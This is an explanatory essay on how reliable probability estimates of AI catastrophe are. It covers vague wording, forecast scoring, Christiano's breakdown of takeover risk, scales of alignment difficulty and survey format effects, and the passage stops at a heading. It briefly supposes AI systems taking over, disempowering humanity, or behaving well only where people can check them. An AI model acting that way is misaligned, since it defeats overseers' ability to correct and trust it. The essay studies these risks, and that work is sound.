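# How reliable are probability estimates about loosely described AI alignment outcomes?

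## What these estimates are and what would make them reliable

Probability estimates about AI alignment are numbers people give for how likely it is that advanced AI systems will fail to do what their developers intend, or that a disaster will follow. Most are single percentages attached to a loosely described outcome. One of the most widely read came in September 2026 from Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had written on the social network X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post in full.

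Hubinger was fairly exact about the outcome, that no humans are left alive, and about the period, the decade from his post to September 2036. He was less exact about the number, because "more than 10%" fits a belief of 11% and a belief of 80% equally well. He named no conditions, such as whether governments regulate the industry in the meantime, and he did not say which chains of events count. The British radio station Gaydio reported further remarks in which he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arising when AI builds smarter versions of itself. Those remarks point to one route but leave open whether "AI kills all humans" would also cover a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to design a plague. This matters because the total probability over all routes is at least as large as the probability of any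 one of them. There are many routes, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points to a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that attempts to classify them.

Journalists filled some of these gaps. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, on the San Francisco news site SFist, Maxwell (2026) changed "more than 10%" to "10%" and added "without proper safeguards". Thairath Online's *Anthropic Researcher Warns Over 10% Chance AI Could Exterminate All Humans* (2026) added "if development continues without controls". Neither condition is in Hubinger's post, and adding one changes which probability is being estimated. An unconditional probability is an average over futures with and without safeguards, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone puts the chance of good safeguards at 50%,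 and the risk at 2% with them and 18% without. That person's unconditional estimate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%. A reporter who writes "10% without safeguards" understates the person's 18% estimate by almost half.

Some accounts also moved the deadline earlier. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post correctly but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) has the same deadline and wrongly credits the number to Coxon. The year probably comes from Coxon's "end of the decade", which became "by 2030" in the *Fortune* headline *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). The merged version joins Hubinger's number, which covered a longer period, to the deadline from Coxon, who gave no number. If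 the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030. It would be even less if most of the risk comes from later systems, as Hubinger's remark about present models suggests.

### Credence, alignment and p(doom)

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, given as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, Hubinger's credence in human extinction by AI within the decade is some number above 0.1. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so someone has to ask for it. This is called elicitation, and it can be anything from a casual question on a podcast to a formal protocol with written definitions.

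AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in accordance with human goals and values. Alignment difficulty is how much work, and of what kind, developers need to do before advanced systems reliably do what the developers intend. Difficulty alone does not determine whether there is a disaster. Developers might find the problem very hard and stop in time, or they might solve it and see a hostile government use the obedient systems to kill people. In the LessWrong post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. To show what "hard" might mean, he used a graph by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah that lays out different levels of difficulty. The graph is needed because "alignment proves hard" is a vague scenario, meaning one whose wording does not settle borderline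 cases. For example, ten years of expensive but successful work might or might not count as hard.

P(doom) is the informal name for someone's probability that AI causes a disaster. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Shendruk defines it as extinction only. The best-known figures vary just as much in the outcome they refer to. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues quote two from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) has one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) has one from Christiano, an alignment researcher.

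| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | none stated | Axios |
| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | next 20 years | none stated | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Hinton | over 50% | "the existential threat" | none stated | none stated | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated | Axios |
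| Christiano | 1 in 3 | a superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists | one year | no slowing down | Patel |

Hinton's two numbers don't necessarily contradict each other, since "the existential threat" may include much more than extinction within 20 years. Christiano's figure is for a capability and does not by itself give the probability that anyone dies.

Lists of p(doom) figures leave all this out. Shendruk's own list puts Amodei at 10–25% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, above 95%. Some of that gap may come from wording. Yudkowsky also co-wrote *The Problem*, which predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Amodei's figure has no such condition, so he could in principle accept a much higher number for that case. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain if both men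 answered an identical question. Whatever remained would be disagreement about what will happen, which better wording cannot remove.

In the comment reproduced as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky objects to the term first because the useful quantity is the probability of doom conditional on what people do, and second because "people with the same numbers may have wildly different models". The second objection holds even for a perfectly worded question. Two people can both answer 20% but want different laws because one is thinking of engineered plagues and the other of a machine takeover.

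### Three demands on an estimate

Calling an estimate reliable can mean that it is stable, that it is consistent, or that it is accurate.

Stability means that a person gives the same answer when asked the same question later, provided they have learned nothing relevant in between. The condition is needed because someone who moves from 10% to 20% after a serious AI incident may be reasoning well. Hinton's estimates of 10% and "more than 50%" cannot be used to test stability, since he was answering different questions.

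Consistency means that equivalent wordings get equivalent answers. Someone who gives 10% to "AI kills all humans before 2037" should give 90% to "AI does not kill all humans before 2037". Their probability of extinction by 2030 also should not exceed their probability of extinction by 2036, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format when the thing asked about stays the same. Anchoring, the pull of a number or example seen beforehand, can shift an answer even when the wording does not change.

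Accuracy means that the answers match what happens. A single probability strictly between 0 and 1 can hardly be refuted by a single event, so accuracy is a property of many forecasts taken together. One part of it is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. A common overall measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. The score is the average over all N forecasts:

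Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose seven of ten events happen, and Anna gives each of the ten a 70% probability. Her squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each event that happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for each that does not, so her score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Ben gives 90% to the seven that happen and 10% to the three that do not. His squared error is 0.01 for every event, so his score is also 0.01. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that will not. Anna is perfectly calibrated on these ten events and Ben is slightly underconfident, but Ben's forecasts are far more useful because they distinguish the two groups.

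The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so nobody can expect to improve their score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe.

### Writing a question that someone can score

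This arithmetic can't be done until somebody decides whether o is 1 or 0. That decision requires resolution criteria, which are written rules for which observable facts would make the forecast count as true or false. The rules pass the clarity test if a person who knew every future fact, down to each email and death certificate, could say whether the event had happened without asking what the question meant.

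"Will AI alignment prove hard?" fails because the all-knowing person would have to ask hard for whom, by what measure and by when. "Will a leading AI company lose control of one of its models by 2030?" includes an actor and a date but is still too vague. "Leading" has no clear boundary, "by 2030" may or may not include the year 2030, and it is unclear whether an agent that ignores its instructions for an hour is out of control. A third version could use named companies and a public act: "Before 1 January 2031, will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI withdraw a model because it disobeyed instructions?" This is close, but it is still unclear whether a withdrawal would count if it lasted only an afternoon, affected only some customers or had several causes.

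A version that an all-knowing person could answer without asking for clarification might read: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI withdraw an AI model from all paying customers for at least 30 consecutive days, and state on its own website, within the same period, that one reason was that the model acted against instructions?" The resolution criteria would add that the 30 days must end before the deadline, that a legal successor counts as the same company, and that the company's published statement settles the reason even if outsiders doubt it.

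The final question, however, covers much less than the original. Alignment could prove very hard without such an announcement, if companies caught the failures before release or kept quiet about them. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) retells a case from a book by Kees van der Heijden that illustrates this problem. Planners at a mainframe computer maker carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, without thinking seriously about what sort of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not have foreseen laptops and games consoles.

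### Why accuracy is out of reach for extinction

Harford's column discusses Hubinger's post. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years studying expert forecasts, found many of them too vague to hold anyone to account. His remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. A forecast of extinction by AI before a given date can nearly pass the clarity test once someone has settled which routes to extinction count, but nobody would be left to score it if it came true.

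Humanity's survival is weak evidence about which extinction estimates are accurate. A 1% chance of extinction by 2036 implies a 99% chance of survival, and a 10% chance implies 90%, so surviving until 2036 would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Past survival also cannot show that the danger was small, because anyone alive to check the record would find that humanity had survived, however large the danger had been. This applies to Shendruk's point that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time.

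Scoring forecasts of lesser disasters would partly get around this problem. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, and these "might well tell us something about larger risks". By Harford's account, the forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Hubinger's figure is more than twice as high, even though it is for a worse outcome and an earlier date. Because the death of everyone includes the death of a billion, those differences cannot explain the gap, which looks like real disagreement about the world. A good record on smaller disasters would count in the AI forecasters' favour to the extent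 that large and small disasters have the same causes. It would count for less if the danger comes from a kind of self-improving system that has never caused a small disaster.

Shendruk concludes that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", and Hinton, who has offered several such numbers, told CNN that anyone who estimates them is making a wild guess. That is a mostly fair description of the evidence behind the numbers. But some hunches can still be better than others, and researchers can test their stability and consistency now, without waiting for 2036. They can ask the same people again after a month, or split a group at random and give each half a different but equivalent wording of the question. If the typical answer is 5% under one wording and 20% under the other, at least one of those figures is badly off, whatever the outcome.

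Passing such tests proves much less than failing them. One person may say 1% and another 50%, and both may give the same answer for years, however the question is worded, without breaking any rule of probability. But if they have the same evidence, they can hardly both be right about how worried to be.

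## Theory: why a vague scenario has no single probability

Two people's p(doom) figures can differ because of wording as well as beliefs about the future. Ecologists have a similar problem with words like "endangered". *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) separates epistemic uncertainty, which is about determinate facts, from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from language. The number of frogs in a pond is a determinate fact even if nobody has counted them, but whether 40 frogs make a "small" population depends partly on what "small" means.

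### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing conditions

Linguistic uncertainty in AI forecasts has at least three sources. A phrase is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, and vague if it has borderline cases. A question has missing conditions if it leaves out something the answer depends on, such as a deadline. The table applies these distinctions to two common scenarios.

| | "Alignment turns out to be hard" | "Humanity is disempowered" |
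|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the world | Will a model that behaves well where people can check it also behave well where they can't? | Will AI systems become able to overpower governments? |
| Ambiguity | Does "hard" mean expensive, or does it mean that someone needs an idea nobody has had yet? | Does humanity lose power to AI systems, or do most people lose it to a few who command AI systems? |
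| Vagueness | How many years of work make a problem hard? | How many decisions do people have to stop making? |
| Missing conditions | Hard for which AI systems, and with how many researchers? | By when, and after what efforts to prevent it? |

Research can answer the questions in the top row. The questioner can usually remove ambiguity and fill in missing conditions by picking a meaning and adding a date. Vagueness is harder to remove. For example, AI systems in 2060 might run the economy and draft every law, while people live well and have a veto that they never use. Someone could know every fact about that world and still be unsure whether to call humanity disempowered, so the scenario "humanity is disempowered" fails the clarity test.

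Suppose AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and leave humans the solar system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and keeping only one of the galaxy's more than a hundred billion stars is a drastic loss. But plenty of people would call this a good outcome. A person who is 90% sure of this future could sincerely report a very high or a very low risk of existential catastrophe, depending on which view they take.

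Making a vague scenario precise can change the question. In 1990 the risk analysts Granger Morgan and Max Henrion wrote that linguistic imprecision is "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking". *Being Vague about Risk Assessment* recounts that the philosopher Mark Colyvan quotes this line to dispute it. Morgan and Henrion are right about missing dates, which are easy to add. Anyone can also set a threshold for a vague word, for instance by defining humanity as disempowered once AI systems control more than half of the world's wealth. But the question is then about wealth, and answering it doesn't address worries about elections or armies.

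### One set of beliefs, four answers

Suppose Clara divides the future of AI into five outcomes, exactly one of which will happen.

| Outcome | Clara's credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Every human dies | 4% | 4% |
| People survive under harsh AI rule | 6% | 10% |
| People live comfortably but have no control | 15% | 25% |
| People keep control but lose much of what the future could have been worth | 20% | 45% |
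| Things go well | 55% | 100% |

Clara could defend four different answers if an interviewer asked for her p(doom). Her probability is 4% if doom means extinction, 10% if it also includes harsh AI rule, 25% if it includes any loss of control, and 45% if it also includes a badly wasted future. The largest answer is more than eleven times the smallest, although her beliefs are the same in each case. If one newspaper printed 4% in January and another printed 45% in June, readers would think something had happened to make her far more pessimistic.

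Paul Christiano has given different probabilities for different descriptions of an AI catastrophe. In an interview on the podcast Bankless, he spoke of a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. Fortune (2023) quotes that figure next to another from the same interview, a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. In 2023, after noticing that people were misinterpreting numbers from a podcast, he wrote separate answers to several versions of the question, using "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

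| Outcome | Christiano's credence | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

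The two podcast figures now look compatible. "50-50" is close to the 46% for a ruined future, and 10–20% contains the 11% for mass death through takeover. Christiano also expects most people to survive in half of all takeovers, since mass death accounts for 11 of the 22 percentage points he assigns to takeover. Someone who mistook his takeover figure for an extinction figure would roughly double his estimate of death by AI takeover.

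Even this careful list leaves some ambiguity. Christiano explained that "most humans die" meant more than half of them, but that in the 46% total he had treated the 9% as if it were the chance of extinction, which he admitted was imprecise. He also warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. More definitions would not remove that instability.

Changing the assumed conditions changed Christiano's estimates at least as much as changing the definitions did. The figures in the list assume that people will do their best to prevent a takeover. If nobody made any effort, he put the chance that human-built systems take over at about 50%, up from 15%. If the neglect continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition. A company that wants to sell a useful product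 has to make it follow instructions to some extent, so it is unclear which ordinary engineering work the condition excludes.

### How much of a disagreement is about words

When two people give different numbers, a little algebra can divide the gap between them. Let P₁ and P₂ be the credences of the two people, and let A₁ and A₂ be the events that each of them means by "doom". Adding and subtracting P₁(A₂), which is the first person's credence in what the second person means, gives:

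P₁(A₁) − P₂(A₂) = [P₁(A₁) − P₁(A₂)] + [P₁(A₂) − P₂(A₂)]

The first bracket compares one person's credences in two different events, so it measures the difference due to how the words are interpreted. The second measures the difference in beliefs, because it compares two people's credences in the same event.

Suppose Clara puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%, meaning that humans die or lose control, and David puts it at 2%, meaning that every human dies. Suppose also that Clara thinks extinction is 4% likely. Of the 23 points between their estimates, 21 (25 − 4) come from their different definitions and 2 (4 − 2) come from different beliefs about extinction.

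But this calculation leaves out what David thinks about loss of control. Suppose he puts it at 35%, because he thinks comfortable obsolescence is quite likely. Splitting the gap using his credences instead of Clara's gives (25 − 35) + (35 − 2), so differences in belief account for −10 points and differences in definition for 33. Clara is slightly more worried than David about extinction but considerably less worried about loss of control. So the share of the gap that comes from definitions has no unique value, because it depends on which definition they use to compare their beliefs.

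Equal estimates can be just as misleading. Clara and Erik might both say 10%, but Clara means extinction or harsh AI rule, while Erik means extinction alone. If Clara's 10% is made up of 4% for extinction and 6% for harsh AI rule, Erik thinks extinction is two and a half times as likely as she does. Their estimates match only because the 6 points Clara adds for harsh AI rule cancel the 6-point difference in their beliefs about extinction.

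The only way to find all this out is to ask everybody about every definition. No statistical treatment of the published figures, Clara's 25% and David's 2%, can recover Clara's credence in extinction or David's credence in loss of control. Christiano's list supplies this information for one person, and it had an immediate effect on at least one reader. That reader put the chance of a ruined future at 80–90% and had thought Christiano's figure was nearer 20% than 50%. If we take 85% for the reader and assume they had been thinking of Christiano's 22% for takeover, the gap shrinks from 63 points to 39 once both figures refer to a ruined future, which leaves a large disagreement about the world.

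With four definitions of doom, three deadlines and two assumptions about safety work, full questioning already takes 24 questions, and few people have thought about that many versions of doom. The belief bracket also isolates differences in belief only if everyone interprets the definition the same way. If Clara and David mean different things by "harsh", part of their apparent difference in belief is still a difference in words.

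### Why scales of alignment difficulty blur

People can at least list doom outcomes from worst to best, but it is less obvious what a list for "alignment turns out to be hard" should contain. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable.

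Two forecasters could expect the same events but assign them to different scenarios, because the boundaries between these categories are unclear. Anthropic itself describes "medium-easy", "medium-hard" and "near-pessimistic" cases. If alignment would take 40 years of research and companies will build superintelligence in five, the scenario is intermediate because the problem is solvable. But the sensible response would be to stop building superintelligence, which is Anthropic's response to the pessimistic end of the range. If a simple technique from 2025 turns out to be enough, the scenario is also hard to classify, because the technique did not exist in 2023 but calling it a substantial scientific effort would be an exaggeration.

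The play-money prediction market *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* avoids the borderline cases by having traders bet on which scenario Anthropic will endorse, since anyone can check a public statement. In 2025 its few traders put 56% on intermediate, 11% on optimistic, 4% on pessimistic and 29% on no such statement before 2030. These are forecasts of what a company will say about its own field, and the company could be wrong.

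Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) uses a finer scale. It ranks scenarios by which technique would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world drastically. At level 1, systems do roughly what people mean without special effort. At level 2, training models on human ratings of their behaviour is enough. Level 4 requires methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided, and level 6 requires tools that detect deception inside the model. By level 9, researchers have to abandon deep learning, the technology behind all current leading models, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

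Adding more levels to the scale does not make the underlying quantity clearer. Martin describes the scale as ordinal, so the steps have an order but no fixed size, and he suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. An average of several people's answers would therefore mean little. The order follows how many failures each technique can handle, and Martin allows that a technique higher up might turn out to be easier to develop than one below it, in which case a "harder" world would need less work.

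Martin defines difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to make a system conform to human values "well enough" to reduce the risks, and he describes two readings of "well enough". On the first, a technique has to keep working however intelligent the system becomes. On the second, it only has to work on systems capable enough to make the world safer, for example by doing alignment research themselves. Suppose training on human ratings works for an AI that can automate alignment research but fails for anything smarter. The same facts about AI would then put the world at level 2 on the second reading and at a higher level on the first.

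The answer also depends on which AI the question is about. Martin placed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, between levels 2 and 3 and thought its successor might need level 5. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. A follow-up to the ten levels, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, also considers the "high impact tasks" that an AI would have to perform. Someone who thinks a modest system could do those tasks can call alignment easy and still agree with a pessimist about every more powerful system.

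Chris Olah's graph, which Hubinger used in 2025, compares the difficulty of alignment with that of famous projects. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP (a notoriously deep problem in theoretical computer science), to impossible. Hubinger thinks alignment is trivial or about as hard as the steam engine if developers only have to train away misbehaviour that they can easily detect. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible, and he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

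Comparisons like these are vivid but hard to measure. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, tries to convert them into person-years using rough estimates from AI models. Its author first had to decide whether "steam engine" meant inventing the whole machine or only stopping it from exploding, and chose the safety work, which was estimated at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years. The estimate for Apollo, including the rocketry that led up to it, was about 3.5 million. P versus NP was estimated at 6,000 to 60,000, about the same as steam engine safety, even though the graph puts it well beyond Apollo. The post concludes that past Apollo the scale measures the need for a new kind of idea rather than the amount of work.

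The post also estimates that people have put 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into AI safety and that the work might be 10–20% done. Together, those figures imply that the whole job would take 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The low end fits the steam-engine label, but the high end is nine times the highest steam-engine estimate, so the post's own estimates don't settle which label applies.

Effort causes a further problem because it affects the outcome as well as being a measure of difficulty. If alignment needs 50,000 person-years, 1,000 researchers would take 50 years and 10,000 might take five. People would probably remember alignment as a hard problem in the first case and a manageable one in the second. A forecaster who expects AI systems to do most of the research could also call the problem easy, because humans will do little of the work.

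At least one argument over Olah's graph may be entirely about what words mean. Hubinger wrote that researchers are up to the challenge if alignment is only as hard as the steam engine, and the LessWrong post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disagrees. A commenter replied that, as they understood it, the steam-engine scenario is one in which researchers can test their methods and the methods carry over to superintelligence. Anyone who expects failure, the commenter argued, just thinks alignment is harder than that. If the commenter is right, the two sides could have the same expectations about AI.

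### Ranges and weights

One possible repair is to give a vague outcome a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In *Vague Chance?* (2016), the philosopher Seamus Bradley described an urn with 70 marbles, of which 10 are clearly red, 20 are clearly orange and 40 are borderline shades. The chance of drawing a red marble is at least 10/70, because 10 marbles are clearly red, and at most 50/70, because 20 are clearly not red. Measuring the marbles more carefully would not narrow the range, because 40 would still be borderline even to someone who knew the exact hue of each one.

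These two bounds are a lower and an upper probability. If Clara treats extinction as clearly doom, a good future as clearly not doom and the other three outcomes as borderline, her p(doom) is 4% to 45%, and her probability of "not doom" is 55% to 96%. The two lower bounds add up to 59%, and the remaining 41% is her credence in the borderline outcomes. The bounds on p(doom) correspond roughly to betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if doom happens, a referee settles borderline cases, and the holder can collect even after extinction. If Clara assumes that the referee will always rule against her, she should pay no more than 4p for a ticket and sell one for no less than 45p.

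Reporting the range is honest, but the range is easy to misread. Most people would take "4% to 45%" to mean that Clara is unsure what will happen, even though all five of her credences are exact. The range may also be too wide to act on. A government that wants to pause AI development if the risk exceeds 10% could not use it to decide. The ends of the range are also vague. If Clara decides that harsh AI rule is clearly doom rather than a borderline case, the lower bound rises from 4% to 10%.

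Another repair keeps the single number and lets an outcome count partly. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, proposed this for fuzzy events, which can happen to a degree. Each outcome x gets a weight μ(x) between 0 and 1 for how well the word fits it, and the probability of the fuzzy event is the weighted sum:

P(doom) = Σ μ(x) × p(x)

Suppose Clara counts extinction as doom with a weight of 1, harsh AI rule with 0.9, comfortable life without control with 0.5, lost value with 0.2 and a good future with 0. The result is 1 × 4% + 0.9 × 6% + 0.5 × 15% + 0.2 × 20% = 20.9%. The same credences with weights of 1, 1, 0.2, 0 and 0 give 13%. The two results differ only because of a disagreement about what "doom" means, which the weights make explicit.

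Bradley credits this method to the philosopher Nicholas Smith and applies it to the urn to show where it goes wrong. If each borderline marble is red to degree ½ and orange to degree ½, the chance of red is (10 + 20)/70 = 3/7 and the chance of orange is 4/7. Smith's rule for "or" takes the larger of the two degrees, so "red or orange" gets a chance of only 5/7, even though every marble in the urn is red or orange. His rule for "and" takes the smaller degree, so "red and orange" gets 2/7, even though the two colours exclude each other. By the same rules, Clara's probability that the future will be "doom or not doom" is 87.9%. A defender could try a different rule for "or".

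Bradley also considers denying that vague events have chances at all. This is reasonable for bets, where both sides need to know who has won. But it would mean giving up the claim that the chance of drawing a red marble is at least 1/7, which seems perverse when 10 of the 70 marbles are plainly red. Colyvan goes further, arguing that a proper treatment of uncertainty requires methods other than probability wherever people use vague words.

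Both repairs start from Clara's list and leave out part of it. For AI forecasts, it is simpler to publish all five credences. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction needs her 4%, and one worried about people losing control needs her 25%, but neither needs a probability of "doom".

### Whether to use p(doom) at all

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that p(doom) figures describe the speaker's mind, not the world. It contrasts them with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. If Graunt had doubled his figure, the records would have shown he was wrong. Someone with a p(doom) of 30% can fit that number to any future, and can raise or lower it by imagining a different route to disaster. The essay adds that there is no obvious class of events similar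 to extinction from which to calculate a frequency.

The essay also argues that defenders of p(doom) estimates should either treat them as rough heuristics, and stop multiplying them by the value of the future to decide where money goes, or hold them to the standards for serious policy inputs. It recommends that researchers instead test narrower claims, for example that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive. It notes that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability for the next one.

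The warning about expected-value calculations is sound, but the broader conclusion goes too far. Most of the argument doesn't depend on vagueness, since it would apply equally to "every human is dead by 1 January 2037", which has hardly any borderline cases. A credence in that statement belongs to a person, but it is about the world, and how good a guide it is depends on what the person knows. The essay also says that AI risk deserves attention. It is hard to see why unless someone can judge extinction by AI to be likelier than extinction by vacuum cleaners, and that judgement is a rough probability without a number.

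Yudkowsky's objections are more practical. He also argues in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, that forcing intuitions into numbers may distort the intuitions, and that people now use p(doom) like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Replacing the number with this question does not remove the linguistic uncertainty, because, as people replying to him pointed out, the question is also vague. It leaves open whose policy it is, and whether "prevent" means cutting the risk to 10%, to 1% or to nothing.

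Some who replied defended the practice in a narrower form. One said that "What's your P(AI takeover)?" is a perfectly reasonable question and that anyone working to prevent a takeover should have a rough answer. Another recommended giving a numerical range rather than saying "probably" or "very unlikely", because people mean different things by those words. They wanted at least two figures, one assuming superintelligence is built soon with present techniques, and one with all things considered. A critic objected that developers will use different techniques by then, so the first figure may greatly overstate the danger, and that people will keep confusing the two figures.

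A rough number can still carry information, and the algebra above gives some idea of how much. If two people have identical beliefs but one uses a wider definition of doom, the gap between their answers equals the credence they both give to the outcomes that only the wider definition includes. For two people with Clara's beliefs, that is at most 41 points. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball debated AI, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Wording alone could explain that gap only if both men gave about 90% to futures that Tegmark calls doom and Ball doesn't. This is possible, but it is much more likely that they expect different things to happen. If two people answered 10% and 25%, we couldn't tell whether they had different expectations or just different definitions without asking more questions.

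## Surveys of AI researchers that varied the wording

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has given random groups of AI researchers different wordings of the same questions. Large random groups hold about the same beliefs on average, so a big gap between their answers must come mostly from the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 738 people in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023.

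The team sent the 2023 wave of the survey to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 15% of the 18,459 people with working email addresses replied. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so many of the results come from groups of several hundred.

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, said in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon" (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), but the 2023 wave still seems to be the latest one published.

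Newer surveys by other researchers are hard to compare with the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. In the 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress, but the question was which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic, and the five options did not include a complete stop. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but we can't tell by how much from these two percentages.

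### Asking for a year or for a probability

The team asked every timing question in two formats. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half the respondents gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

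In the fixed-years format, respondents give the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the number of years by which that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. All six answers are points on the same curve, so a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will be feasible within 20 years should write "50%" for 20 years in the first format and "20 years" for 50% in the second.

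The question format made a large difference. People asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Each group had more than 800 members. Asking for probabilities had also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The cause is unknown, but asking when the probability will reach 90% may suggest that it will get there fairly soon. Respondents could write "never", and some did, but doing so takes more confidence than putting a low percentage next to "40 years".

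In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) did not know which format was more accurate and gave the two equal weight. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. This widely quoted year is therefore a compromise between two groups that disagreed by 17 years. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the curve fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

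Comparisons over time are more reliable. The combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is less than the gap between the formats. But both surveys used the same formats, so the format effect should largely cancel out. Even in the later of the two 2023 forecasts, HLMI was 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

### Tasks or occupations

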